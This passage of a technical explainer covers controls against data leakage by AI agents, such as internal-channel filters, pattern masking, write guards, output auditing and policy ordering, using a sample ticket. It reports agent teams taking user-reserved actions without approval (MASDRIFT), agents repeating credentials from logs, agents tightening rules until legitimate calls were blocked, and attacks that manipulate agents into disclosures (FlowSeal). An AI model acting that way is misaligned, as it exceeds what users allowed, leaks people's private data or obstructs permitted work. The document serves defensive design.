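The usual filters do not reduce internal leakage. In scenarios without an attacker, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31%. A privacy prompt cut leaks in the final answer from 48% to 19% and internal leakage from 31% to 29%.

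#### AgentLeak's filter on internal channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for messages between agents and for writes to shared memory. It masked every private field that the channel wasn't allowed to carry. They tested it in 120 scenarios with CrewAI and LangChain, two frameworks for building agents.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal leakage | 31.5% | 2.4% |
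| External leakage | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Tasks completed | 78.6% | 73.9% |

External leakage stayed the same because the filter covered only the internal channels. Task completion fell by an estimated 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2), mostly in tasks where one agent legitimately needed data from the other. Completion fell much more, to between 35% and 65%, when El Yagoubi and colleagues prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data in 50 other scenarios.

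This filter had a large advantage over ordinary pattern masking because each scenario listed its private fields and which of them each channel could carry. Filtering this way is more like searching for registered secrets than for suspicious strings.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the 184 rephrased cases, because a filter that masks only exact values couldn't remove 92% of internal leakage if four in five leaks were paraphrases. Perhaps the agents mostly quoted the data in these 120 scenarios, or the filter did more than match text. Either way, an organisation without such a list shouldn't expect to reach 2.4%.

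#### The unmasked gateway log

A log can expose sensitive data that was masked elsewhere. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run continuously on a user's computer with access to files and credentials. They ran 406 tasks on three platforms (OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw) with five models. Each task included unique dummy credentials, and a program searched nine output channels for copies of them.

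All three platforms mask known credential patterns on the user's screen. But the gateway, which passes the agent's calls to the tools, writes each call and its arguments unmasked to a log file. In ten of the tasks, the user later makes a harmless troubleshooting request, such as asking which tool calls the agent made recently. The agent opens the log and repeats the credentials from the earlier calls in its reply.

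Niu and colleagues scored each task from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dummy credential leaked. Most combinations of platform and model lost most of the points on these ten tasks. On SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added security, the average ranged from 0.03 with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.6. SeClaw records its tool calls in more detail than the other two platforms, so its score depended on whether the model left the credentials out. But the log is one of the nine channels, so a low score can reflect credentials the gateway wrote to the log as well as those the agent repeated.

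The obvious fix is to mask the arguments before the gateway writes them, which Niu and colleagues consider the most productive short-term improvement for OpenClaw. Masking can make debugging harder, because engineers may need the exact arguments to find out why a call failed. Stable placeholders would help, because engineers could still tell when two calls used the same key.

The boundary could also mask the credential later, when the agent reads the log, because the file's contents are a tool output like any other. This works only if file access goes through the boundary too.

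#### Memory, errors and images

An agent's memory can keep a secret long after the original task ends. In 20 of Niu and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the main findings for later. If the agent also saves the file's credentials, an innocent question in another conversation can lead it to retrieve them.

Memory products may still store personal data. *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, part of AWS's guidance for developers building agents on its cloud, explains that AgentCore Memory removes personal data from its long-term records by default but keeps the original content in short-term memory. Developers who must not store personal data at all have to filter it out before writing to memory. This filtering can also remove details the agent will legitimately need later, such as a customer's preferred phone number.

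AWS recommends the same filter for user-facing replies, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs. All four carry text the agent has already produced or stored, so a filter placed only there runs too late to replace masking at the tool boundary.

Developers can easily overlook error messages because they rarely think of them as data. A failed database call may return the address it tried, including the password. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the agent gets only a generic failure message when a call is blocked by policy. For other errors, the connector must make the message safe, refuse the call or document the remaining leak. A generic message is the safest choice, but the model then can't use the error to correct its call. Masking only the credential keeps most of the error useful for that purpose, but it has all the weaknesses of masking any other text.

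Pattern masking needs text recognition to work on images, and in tests by Moon and colleagues this approach left parts of some values visible. A boundary without text recognition can withhold screenshots, but then the agent can't see the error dialog a screenshot was meant to show.

Messages between agents can bypass the tool boundary, and Millstone and colleagues state that their boundary doesn't secure them. An organisation that runs several agents would therefore also need a filter on those messages, like the one El Yagoubi and colleagues tested.

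### Harmless text masked by mistake

Pattern masking can also hide values that aren't sensitive. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that an internal ticket number such as `TIC-987-65-4321` can match the rule for US social security numbers. If masking replaces the digits with `[SSN]`, the agent can't open the ticket. A person would probably work out what had happened, but the agent may report that the ticket doesn't exist.

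Small false alarm rates add up over a task. If pattern masking wrongly masks something in 1% of tool outputs, an agent that reads 30 outputs has about a 26% chance of encountering at least one mistake.

Not every masking mistake matters, but a team whose agent fails one task in ten for no visible reason will look for the cause and may well remove the masking. AWS lists overly broad masking as a common error because it can degrade the output so much that users work around the filter. AWS gives no figures for how often this happens, and none of the studies discussed here measured it.

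A false alarm does more harm when the filter blocks the whole text than when it masks only the match. AWS recommends masking most sensitive data but blocking credentials and private keys. This is sensible for a final answer, since the agent rarely needs to repeat a key. In a tool output, blocking would withhold all of OPS-214 because of one string, even if that string were only a commit ID that looked like a key.

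The operator can reduce false alarms by exempting fields with a known format, such as the ticket number, or by requiring a nearby word like "SSN". Both methods leave small gaps, since someone may paste a real secret into an exempt field or write a social security number without a label.

Placeholders that the boundary can restore are a better remedy for many tasks. If the agent receives `[SSN_1]` and passes it to the ticket system, the boundary puts the original number back and the call succeeds, even though the rule should not have masked it. The boundary should restore a value only in calls to the tool that returned it. Otherwise, an agent could send a real social security number to an outside address without reading it.

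Logging what each rule masks makes bad rules easier to find. AWS advises operators to log the type of data, the action and the destination for every decision. A rule that fires on half of all tickets is almost certainly wrong. The log should leave out the masked values, or it will expose the data the rules were meant to hide.

### The case for dropping the filter

A filter that has this many gaps and fails open arguably does more harm than good. A data owner who would otherwise forbid agents to read raw ticket descriptions may allow it, believing that the filter masks any secrets. Support staff may stop moving passwords out of tickets, and the security team may stop revoking exposed keys because it no longer hears about them. If this adds more exposure than the filter prevents, the organisation would be safer replacing the filter with stricter rules about what agents may read.

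None of the studies here measured whether people become less careful in this way, but it is possible to calculate how much less careful they would have to be. Let r be the filter's recall, and suppose that reliance on the filter multiplies the number of secrets in the agents' tool outputs by k. For every secret that would have reached a model without the filter, k(1 − r) now do. The filter causes a net increase only if

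k > 1 / (1 − r)

| Recall | Increase in secrets needed to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 10 times as many |
| 50% | More than twice as many |
| 18% | More than 1.22 times as many |

For API keys in known formats, a recall near 90% is realistic. People would have to put ten times as many keys in front of agents to cancel the filter's benefit, which is hard to believe. For private facts in prose, recall is closer to the 18% from AgentLeak's markers and patterns, so a 22% increase in exposure would cancel the benefit, and that is easy to imagine. The argument that masking backfires by encouraging people to expose more data is therefore weak for keys and fairly strong for personal and business information. An organisation that describes pattern masking as protection for medical or legal notes is probably making itself less safe.

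Pattern masking is the only one of the three controls that can hide keys within text the agent has to read. Field stripping would remove the whole description, and a write guard does not affect what the agent reads. If the organisation drops pattern masking and keeps the task, every key in every description will reach the model.

In the test by Millstone and colleagues, adding pattern masking to all the other controls cut the trace failure rate by a further 11.5 percentage points. But they warn that the benchmark doesn't guarantee protection for free text.

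It is therefore sensible to keep the filter but ignore it when deciding what an agent may access. The data owner should assume that nothing in a text field will be masked when deciding whether an agent may read it. If the agent should not see the admin password in OPS-214, somebody has to change that password and remove it from the ticket.

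## Write guards: fields an agent may not set

Pattern masking changes only what the agent reads, but the agent working on OPS-214 also writes to the ticket. Its proposed update would lower the priority, which nobody asked for. A write guard is a rule that prevents such changes by naming fields the agent may not set. The tool boundary enforces the rule by removing those fields from the update or refusing the whole update.

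### How the guard changes an update

Suppose the policy forbids triage agents to set `priority`. The boundary then handles the proposed update, which also sets the status to `in_progress`, as follows:

1. As with a read, the connector translates the call and the boundary checks that a policy rule permits it. The connector also lists the fields that the call would set.
2. The boundary removes `priority`, provided that the ticket system keeps the old value when an update leaves this field out.
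3. It sends the rest, `{ "status": "in_progress" }`, to the ticket system.

OPS-214 is now in progress and its priority is still high. The boundary could block the priority change without evaluating the model's reason for it or whether it was a good idea.

As with field stripping, the data owner and the agent's developer can both add restrictions. If W is the set of fields in the proposed update, and D<sub>S</sub> and D<sub>A</sub> are the fields that the owner and the developer forbid, the ticket system receives

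W′ = W \ (D<sub>S</sub> ∪ D<sub>A</sub>)

where \ means "without".

If the agent had proposed only the priority change, removing it would leave an empty update. The boundary should then refuse the call, because returning "success" would mislead the agent. A partly removed update can also mislead it. If the ticket system returns "OPS-214 updated", the agent may tell its user that it lowered the priority. Millstone and colleagues say that the operator must make the narrower update visible to the responsible user, and must log enough to reconstruct it without copying sensitive values into the log. A response that lists the fields that actually changed would meet much of this requirement.

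In the production system they describe, the boundary can also remove forbidden fields from the tool's advertised input schema, which makes the model less likely to propose them. The check on the call is still necessary because a model can send a field that isn't in the schema.

A guard can list either the forbidden fields or the permitted ones. Millstone and colleagues define an allowlist in their formal model, but the rules in their prototype list the forbidden fields. As with field stripping, an allowlist is safer because it also blocks fields that the vendor adds later.

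### Blocking a tool, limiting a value and checking a text

Cloudflare, a company that runs network and security services for websites, has a product with nearly the same name that does something different. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe how the company controls what its employees' agents may do through 27 internal MCP servers. All of these began as read-only servers. Before allowing more writes, Cloudflare gave every tool a setting that enables or disables it and one of four risk tiers:

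- **Read only:** searching issues, for example.
- **Minimal impact:** adding a reaction or marking a notification as read.
- **Contained write:** adding a comment or updating an issue field.
- **Critical:** merging code, starting a production deployment or deleting records in bulk.

Cloudflare disabled the tool that merges code because a merge there usually triggers a deployment. If an agent calls it anyway, WriteGuard records the attempt and blocks the call before the tool's code runs.

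A tool-level block applies to the whole tool. Changes to the status and priority of OPS-214 would normally go through the same update tool, so enabling it permits both and disabling it prevents both. But a tool-level block needs no list of fields, which makes it much easier to apply to dozens of servers. It is also the better control for a tool that an agent should never use.

Roe-Meschke and Johnson begin with an invented case in which an employee's clean-up agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Neither control would necessarily stop this, because each call changes only the status, which a field-level guard may permit, through a tool that Cloudflare may have enabled. WriteGuard would at least label each change with the agent session behind it, which would help staff find the agent. Stopping the agent would require a limit on the number of updates. The design by Millstone and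 colleagues includes rules based on such counts, but their prototype doesn't run them.

A separate control limits a value's range. For example, a support agent might be allowed to set a refund, but only up to $50. Millstone and colleagues call this clamping, and it requires the connector schema to declare whether lower or higher values are more restrictive, because a lower refund is more cautious but deleting logs after fewer days is not. Neither of the schemas in their prototype declares this, so they tested clamping only on synthetic cases. Silently changing some amounts also seems unwise. If the agent has promised a customer $80, refusing the call is better than paying $50.

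| Control | What it decides | Possible effect on OPS-214 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool block | Whether the agent may use the update tool | Both changes go through, or neither does |
| Write guard | Which fields the agent may set | The status changes and the priority doesn't |
| Range limit | Which values a permitted field may take | The priority can't fall below "medium" |
| Content check | What a permitted text may reveal | A comment with the admin password doesn't go through |

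A policy can also hold an update until a person approves it. For example, SecureClaw's check before external actions ties the approval to one exact request.

### When leaving a field out is safe

Removing `priority` protects it only if the ticket system leaves missing fields unchanged. Web services usually offer two kinds of update. In a partial update (HTTP's PATCH method), the caller sends only the changes and the system keeps everything else. In a full replacement (the standard meaning of PUT), the caller sends the complete new record, and the system drops any missing field or fills in a default.

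If the agent sends a full replacement of OPS-214 and the boundary removes `priority` from the request, the write may erase the value the guard was supposed to protect. The boundary must refuse such a call instead.

Field stripping makes full replacements even more dangerous. An agent that never received `internal_notes` can't include them in its new version of the record, so the replacement would delete the notes without any guard being involved. (Masked text that an agent writes back to storage causes related damage.)

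| Operation | Effect of a missing `priority` | What the boundary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Partial update | The value stays "high" | Remove the field and send the rest |
| Full replacement | The system erases the value or sets a default | Refuse the call |
| New ticket | The system chooses a default | Refuse the call, unless somebody has confirmed that the default is safe |

A new record has no stored value to preserve. This matters most for comments, because some ticket systems let the caller mark a comment as internal or public. If the guard removes an "internal" mark and the default is public, the comment becomes public.

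The boundary could preserve the priority in a full replacement by reading its current value and adding it to the request. But if a colleague changes the priority between the read and the write, the boundary will overwrite the new value with the old one. This method is safe only if the ticket system can reject updates based on an outdated version of the record. Millstone and colleagues don't allow write controls to insert default values at all.

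Some services accept partial updates through PUT, so the method's name doesn't prove how a system behaves. In one common format for partial updates, setting a field to `null` deletes it, so the boundary must remove a blocked field's name as well as its value. A list often counts as a single value, so an agent that may set `labels` can delete all the existing labels by sending one new one.

Even a seemingly harmless omission can have side effects if the removed field belongs with another field in the same update. For example, if an agent closes a ticket with the resolution "duplicate" and the guard removes the resolution, the ticket system may close the ticket as "fixed", its default, and tell the customer that the problem is solved. The connector schema therefore shouldn't mark the resolution as safe to omit from an update that closes a ticket.

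In the prototype by Millstone and colleagues, the boundary relies on the schema's declaration about omission without verifying it. Their evidence for the write guard comes only from partial updates to issues in a mock Jira they built. Their benchmark added the guard and field masking in the same step, so it doesn't isolate the guard's effect. The guard's logic is simple enough that this may not matter much, but a wrong declaration would make the guard destructive.

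An organisation can easily test a declaration by filling every field of a test ticket, sending an update with a single field, then reading the whole ticket back and comparing it with the original. The test needs repeating after each vendor update. It should cover every operation that can change a guarded field, because an agent that may not set `priority` through the update tool might still be able to set it through a bulk-edit tool.

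### Why read rules can't supply the write rules

Deriving the write guard from the field-stripping policy, for instance by letting the agent set any field it may read, would save work. For OPS-214, this rule would permit the priority change, since the agent has to read the priority to summarise the ticket properly.

Stripping and masking protect secrecy, which concerns who may learn a value, while write guards protect integrity, which concerns who may determine it. Two models from the 1970s formalize this difference. In Bell and LaPadula's secrecy model, a program may not read data above its clearance, and it may not write to a place with a lower secrecy level, because it could carry secrets there. Biba's integrity model reverses these restrictions, so a program may not write to a place more trustworthy than itself or rely on less trustworthy data.

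A secrecy rule alone permits some bad writes. An agent that can't read `internal_notes` could still overwrite the field without breaking the Bell-LaPadula rules, because the write reveals no secret. Biba's rules would forbid the write if the agent is less trustworthy than the legal department.

Millstone and colleagues therefore give each field a write limit as well as the read limit ℓ(f) used in field stripping. Agent A may set field f only if

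c(A) ≤ ℓ<sub>w</sub>(f)

where c(A) is the agent's corruptibility, meaning how easily bad data can influence what it writes, and ℓ<sub>w</sub>(f) is the highest corruptibility that the field tolerates. Neither limit follows from the other. They give the example of a service that resists injected instructions but accepts text that a model has produced. It may be safe to show such a service a secret and unsafe to let it change a record.

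All four combinations can occur in one ticket:

| | Agent may write | Agent may not write |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent may read** | `status` | `priority` |
| **Agent may not read** | `internal_notes`, if it can only add a line | `reporter_email` |

An agent might reasonably leave a note for the legal department without being able to read the department's other notes. This requires an append operation, because an ordinary update would replace the existing notes.

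### Mass assignment, the older form of the problem

Web developers had this problem long before agents existed. Many frameworks can copy every value in a web request into the stored field of the same name, so that developers don't have to list the fields. If a user record has a field called `is_admin`, anyone who adds `is_admin=true` to a request to change their profile picture may become an administrator. This vulnerability is called mass assignment. In 2012, a developer used it to add his own login key to the Ruby on Rails project on GitHub, and then added a file to the project's code.

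OWASP's API3:2023 covers excessive data exposure on reads and mass assignment on writes. The usual remedy for mass assignment is an allowlist of the properties a request may change, which is a write guard inside the application.

An agent can send an extra field without an attacker's involvement. A tool's input schema typically lists every field the tool can change, and the model may fill in more of them than the task needs. The ticket system's own protection doesn't help if the agent uses an employee's credential, because the employee may well be allowed to change priorities.

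### How a write guard prevents leaks

Some fields control who can see a record. Suppose OPS-214 had a `visibility` field and the agent set it to "customer" so that the reporter's company could follow progress. Everyone at that company could then read the description, which contains the key and the password, and perhaps the internal notes about the contract.

Field stripping and pattern masking can't prevent this, because they hide data from the model but leave it in the ticket system. Changing the ticket's visibility exposes the original record, including data that the agent never received. Searching the update for sensitive text would also find nothing, because the word "customer" isn't sensitive. A write guard on `visibility` blocks the change regardless of what the agent knows or intends.

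Some fields of this type have less obvious names. Adding someone to a ticket's watcher list may email them the ticket, and moving a ticket to another project can give a whole department access to it. The data owner has to find these fields for each tool, and the fields should probably come first on the guard's list.

A guard can also keep data out of fields that many people read. Ticket systems often show the `summary` in lists, search results and notification e-mails, but show comments only to people who open the ticket. If the agent can write comments but not summaries, fewer people will see any sensitive data it includes by mistake.

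### Sensitive text in a permitted comment

The guard checks the name of a field but not what the agent writes in it. Pattern masking missed the admin password in OPS-214, so the agent could repeat it in a comment: "If the key fails, the reporter suggests logging in as admin with the password maple teapot." The guard allows this comment if the agent is permitted to write comments.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents put private facts where they don't belong. Its 2,150 tasks each involve several tools, cover areas such as healthcare, finance and IT operations, and include no attacker. For every task, a table records which tool needs which private fact. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in a payment note. After each run, the evaluator compares this table with the data that the mock business systems received.

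Hu and colleagues use three measures. TaskSuccess combines whether the agent finished the task, covered the required steps and delivered the required facts. MT-POI is a combined score for unnecessary disclosure across all the tools in a task, where lower is better. FOR is the number of unauthorised disclosures as a percentage of the opportunities for one. Each pairing of a private fact with a tool that doesn't need it counts as one opportunity. If a comment on OPS-214 should contain none of three private facts and the agent includes one, the FOR for that comment is 33.3.

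On the 1,150 tasks written for the benchmark, the nine agents scored between 92.23 and 97.70 for TaskSuccess, but their MT-POI ranged from 19.19 to 28.04. Tickets were the worst destination, with a FOR of 51.43, meaning that roughly half of the opportunities to put an unnecessary private fact in a ticket ended with the fact there. The FOR for messages that hand work to another team was 34.79. Free-text fields were a repeated cause. The ticket figure applies to agents with no defence and depends on how the benchmark defines what each tool needs, but it suggests that an unguarded comment field leaves a large gap in protection.

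#### The compliance notice in MasDrift

The text can be sensitive even when it contains no protected value. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked a team of agents to check a support queue for exposed personal data and draft their findings for the user's review before anybody sent a notice outside. The agents called the tool for external notices three times anyway. Two of the messages said which ticket held a social security number, which held a full card number and which held health information. They also mentioned a fourth ticket, where the customer had consented to the disclosure.

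No digit of the card number left the organisation, so a pattern rule would have had nothing to mask. The third call passed only the draft's identifier, but it had the same effect because the draft contained the findings. A check of the message text would have detected this only by opening the draft.

The user had reserved the notice tool for later approval, so blocking the whole tool would have stopped all three calls. This is therefore an imperfect example of a permitted call with forbidden content. But Xu and colleagues point out that the two failures can occur separately, and a comment tool that the agent needs for its work can carry the same list.

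The benchmark also gives a reason to enforce write rules at the boundary instead of in the agents' instructions. It has 600 ordinary office tasks, each with some actions the user has reserved. Averaged over five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, but teams with supervisors did so in 11.7%. The supervisors often restated the goal without the restriction, usually in their first message to another agent.

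Xu and colleagues then tried two defences. One derived rules from the user's original request and checked every call against them. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. The other passed the rules from agent to agent along with the work, and the agents tightened them so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls they attempted. A write guard resembles the more successful defence because its rule doesn't travel through the agents' messages. However, it enforces a standing policy, so it won't stop a change that the policy normally permits but that a particular user wanted to approve first.

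### Checking what the agent writes

Catching the password in the comment requires examining the text itself. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a language model for this purpose, using agents that perform 389 tasks in working copies of common office services, such as e-mail, chat and a calendar. The auditing model lists the facts the agent has read, with their source, subject and intended recipient. Before the agent sends or posts anything, the model marks each fact to be kept, worded more generally or left out. In the comment on OPS-214, it could replace the sentence about the password with "The reporter suggests a workaround."

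Wang and Zhang compared three questions that the auditor could ask about each fact. The question about appropriateness comes from contextual integrity, a theory in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the people, purpose and setting.

| Defence | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Audit: does this identify another person? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
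| Audit: is this necessary for the task? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Audit: is it appropriate to share this here? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The results are averages over five agents, and a leak counted when at least two of three judging models found one. The audit prevented more than half of the leaks with almost no loss of helpfulness, a far better result than the prompt's. Protected information still leaked in more than one in six tasks. The audit doesn't change the tool outputs, so the data still enters the agent's context.

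#### FlowSeal's check on outgoing text

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, obtained lower leak rates with a stricter design. Their system, FlowSeal, protects the private records of one person from people who write to that person's agent. It works as follows:

1. The owner or a program registers the sensitive records and the people who may receive each of them.
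2. When the agent calls a tool that writes or shares something, a program outside the model intercepts the call and looks up the destination. Writes to trusted recipients pass, and writes to blocked ones don't.
3. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records that this recipient may not have. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".
4. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for permission.

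The checking model never receives the conversation, so an outsider can't directly persuade it that the disclosure is part of a legitimate job. Shim and colleagues designed three attacks that do persuade an ordinary agent. In one, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and false statements about a patient and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but it confirms the statements it leaves on the page.

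| Attack | Items leaked with a consent procedure in the prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| The agent deletes false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| The request and the disclosure use separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Agents with FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across the eight attacks in the evaluation. On harmless requests, they achieved the goal in 72.4% of runs, compared with 75.9% for agents with the best of the other defences.

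Most of this depends on the checking model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that allows everything, 24.9% of the items leaked in the shared-page attack. When they used a rule that blocks everything for unknown recipients, the agents achieved none of the harmless goals. Their proof that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient doesn't cover mistakes by the checking model.

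The checker's main weakness is that it can miss sensitive values when the agent rewords them or places them inside a longer sentence. It can also block harmless text that only names a protected record. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage from 34.7% to 0%, but the test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it didn't measure leaks through paraphrase. Shim and colleagues also suggest an attack they didn't test, in which the agent spreads one fact over several messages that each look harmless.

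FlowSeal is also too cautious when sharing is correct. In a separate test, the agent should have passed the records on, and the owner agreed to every request for permission. With FlowSeal, the agent delivered only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences, partly because it asked for permission less often.

For a ticket agent, it may be easier to control who reads its comments than to check every sentence in them. If a write guard keeps the comments internal, a paraphrase of sensitive data that the filters miss reaches only colleagues, most of whom can open the ticket anyway. Only text that goes to customers then needs a content check, and a false alarm there briefly delays the message while a person reads it.

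## How the layers are ordered and what each one catches

One request from an agent can involve several of these controls, and the result can depend on which runs first. Millstone and colleagues fix the order in their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). "Out of band" means the rules run outside the model, in a program whose policies the agent can't read or change, so they still apply if a malicious ticket misleads the model.

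### One exchange from call to response

Suppose the triage agent asks for up to 1,000 tickets that are open or have a high priority. OPS-214 is one of them. The exchange goes through these stages:

1. The platform running the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call, and the connector translates the call into an operation on a type of record.
2. The boundary permits the call, refuses it or holds it for a decision from outside the agent, such as a person's approval.
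3. The boundary adds conditions to the query and lowers the number of records it may return. If the call is an update, the write guard removes forbidden fields at this point.
4. The boundary calls the ticket system with a credential that the agent never receives.
5. It drops any returned records that the agent may not have.
6. It strips fields from the remaining records.
7. It masks values and credential-shaped strings in the remaining fields.
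8. It cleans the envelope, which is the part of the response around the records, such as the total count, the marker for the next page and any error message.

The boundary chooses a policy based on the agent's identity, so the platform must supply that identity. If the agent could write its own name into the call, it could use the name of an agent with wider access.

The decision in stage 2 and the write guard in stage 3 must come before the ticket system acts, because editing the response can't undo an update. Narrowing the query early is less essential, since stage 5 could drop the same records later, but it keeps those records in the ticket system, where a fault in a later stage can't leak them.

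The boundary has to add its conditions carefully. Suppose the policy limits the agent to the OPS project, and the boundary simply puts that condition in front of the agent's query:

```
project = OPS AND status = open OR priority = high
```

Most query languages evaluate AND before OR, so this returns every high-priority ticket in the company. The safe version puts the agent's query in brackets:

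```
project = OPS AND (status = open OR priority = high)
```

If a connector can't guarantee that both conditions hold, OBPE requires the boundary to refuse the call.

Stage 5 is still necessary because some systems can't express the policy's condition in a query. It has to run before field stripping because a record filter may depend on a field that the agent isn't allowed to read. For example, a policy might limit the agent to tickets from the company's own staff, whose email addresses end in `@example.com`. If stripping removed `reporter_email` first, the filter couldn't tell which tickets came from staff and would have to keep every ticket or drop every ticket.

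The order of stripping and masking matters less because the result is the same either way, but stripping first leaves less text to search.

The boundary corrects the envelope last because the correction depends on the results of the earlier stages. If the ticket system returns a total of 340 matches and the filter keeps 12, the agent can tell from the uncorrected total that 328 tickets are hidden. Policies can't turn this stage off.

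### The data owner's limit and the agent's own policy

OBPE combines two policies. The data owner, who is responsible for the ticket system, sets the first, which applies to every agent, and any call it doesn't permit fails. The second can further restrict a particular agent but can't permit additional calls.

| | Data owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tickets | Permitted | No further rule | Permitted |
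| Updating tickets | Permitted | Hold for approval | Held for approval |
| Projects | All | OPS | OPS |
| Records per response | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | `key`, `summary`, `status`, `description`, `reporter_email` | `key`, `summary`, `status`, `internal_notes` | `key`, `summary`, `status` |

The agent's request for 1,000 tickets also counts as a limit, so the boundary takes the lowest of three numbers:

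min(1000, 500, 100) = 100

If the developer had set the agent's limit to 800, the result would have been 500, because the owner's limit would then be the lowest. Similarly, adding `internal_notes` to the agent's list doesn't give the agent the notes, because `internal_notes` isn't on the owner's list.

Rules within one policy can combine differently. If the owner writes two rules for which records to keep, a record needs to satisfy only one. Field lists still intersect, so adding a second permission for another group of tickets may give the agent more tickets but fewer fields in each.

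This arrangement protects the data owner from a careless agent developer, but not from the owner's mistakes. If the owner accidentally permits `internal_notes` and the agent's policy doesn't exclude it, the boundary will let the notes through.

### Three results about combining rules

Millstone and colleagues prove three results about what they call a policy plan. The plan contains the decision on the call, the narrowed request and the instructions for filtering the response.

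- **Rule order doesn't matter.** The same matching rules produce the same plan in whatever order the boundary reads them.
- **An added restriction never widens access.** Once the data owner's policy permits a call, another restriction can't add fields, raise a limit or loosen a query.
- **The agent's policy can't exceed the owner's.** Everything in the combined plan was already available under the owner's policy alone.

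The proofs are short because most stages combine rules by taking a minimum, intersecting two lists or requiring two conditions at once. The order of the rules makes no difference to any of these operations, and each can only reduce what the agent gets. For an existing limit m and a new limit r, or an existing field list F and a new list G,

min(m, r) ≤ m and F ∩ G ⊆ F

The third result follows from the second. The agent's policy can only add restrictions, so adding it to the owner's plan can't widen that plan.

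All three results depend on five conditions:

1. The platform identifies the agent correctly, and every call and every complete response passes through the boundary.
2. The policies, the connector schema and any outside facts that the rules use stay the same while the boundary calculates the plan.
3. Each stage works as defined. For instance, the boundary joins queries so that both conditions hold, and it enforces the record limit itself if the ticket system ignores it.
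4. The boundary removes a field from a write only where omission is safe, and never inserts a default value.
5. A held call sends nothing to the ticket system until an authorised decision releases that exact call.

The third condition is easy to break, and it failed in the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, where the mock ticket systems mishandled some combined queries. The fifth condition requires more than their released prototype can do, since it can hold a call but can't resume it.

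The results also apply to the plan, not to each page of records. Suppose the owner's policy alone would return the 100 newest tickets in the company. If the agent's policy adds the OPS condition, the agent receives the 100 newest OPS tickets, some of which may be too old to appear on the original page. The agent has gained no new access, because it could have reached those tickets on later pages of the wider query.

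#### Why the second result excludes pattern masking

Proving that a restriction never widens access requires comparing two outcomes to determine which gives the agent less. This is easy for limits and field lists, since 100 is less than 500 and one list can contain another. Masked texts often have no such order. For example, one of the two maskings of the database address discussed earlier hid the whole password but showed the server's name, while the other hid the server's name but showed half the password, so neither reveals strictly less than the other.

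A new pattern rule can also stop an old one from matching, as in that example. Pattern masking still satisfies the first result because OBPE runs the rules in a fixed order. The second result also doesn't cover partial masks, such as the last four digits of a card number.

The proofs describe a model, and the code could differ from it. To check this, Millstone and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the prototype, and their tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour on the test cases. This is good evidence that the prototype combines rules correctly, but it can't show that an organisation has labelled its fields correctly.

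### What each control catches in OPS-214

The table below assumes that the agent needs to read the ticket's description, update its status and write comments. If the agent didn't need to do these things, the organisation could prevent most of these problems by refusing the calls.

| Item at risk | Record controls | Field stripping | Field masking | Pattern masking | Write guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
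| `internal_notes` | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `reporter_email` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| API key in the description | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Password in the description | No | No | No | No | No |
| Change to `priority` | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Password copied into a comment | No | No | No | No | No |

Record controls catch nothing in this ticket because the agent has a good reason to open it. They still keep the agent out of thousands of other tickets, which may well prevent more exposure than the controls in all the other columns combined.

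More than one control can hide the internal notes and the reporter's address, and the best choice depends on what the agent needs to do with them. Pattern masking needs a rule for e-mail addresses, but with one, it can also catch a copy of the address in the description.

Only pattern masking catches the API key, because stripping and field masking would have to hide the whole description.

Only the write guard stops the priority change. Hiding the current priority from the agent wouldn't stop it from setting a new one, and record controls would have to refuse the whole update.

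No control catches the password, because it consists of ordinary words in a field that the agent needs.

The agent can then repeat that password in a comment. The write guard permits this, and OBPE masks patterns only in responses, not in what the agent writes. Even if the boundary ran the same patterns on the comment, they would again not match "maple teapot". A person who approves comments before they are posted might notice the password.

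The API key is safer because pattern masking removed it before the agent could copy it. But a user may paste a key into the request, which doesn't pass through the tool boundary, and the agent could copy that key into a comment. Also running the pattern rules on outgoing text would catch this with little overhead.

Each "Yes" for stripping and masking is also correct only if the boundary covers every copy of the field. Versions of the agent platform OpenClaw before 2026.4.14 missed some copies. Their call for reading settings masked the secrets in the main copies of the configuration but also returned unmasked copies under `sourceConfig` and `runtimeConfig`, so a client with permission to read the settings could still receive API keys and other credentials.

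### When an agent writes a masked value back

The table treats each item separately, but two safe-looking steps can damage a record between them. Suppose the boundary replaces the reporter's address with `[EMAIL_1]`. The agent changes the ticket's status and sends back the whole record, including this line:

```json
"reporter_email": "[EMAIL_1]"
```

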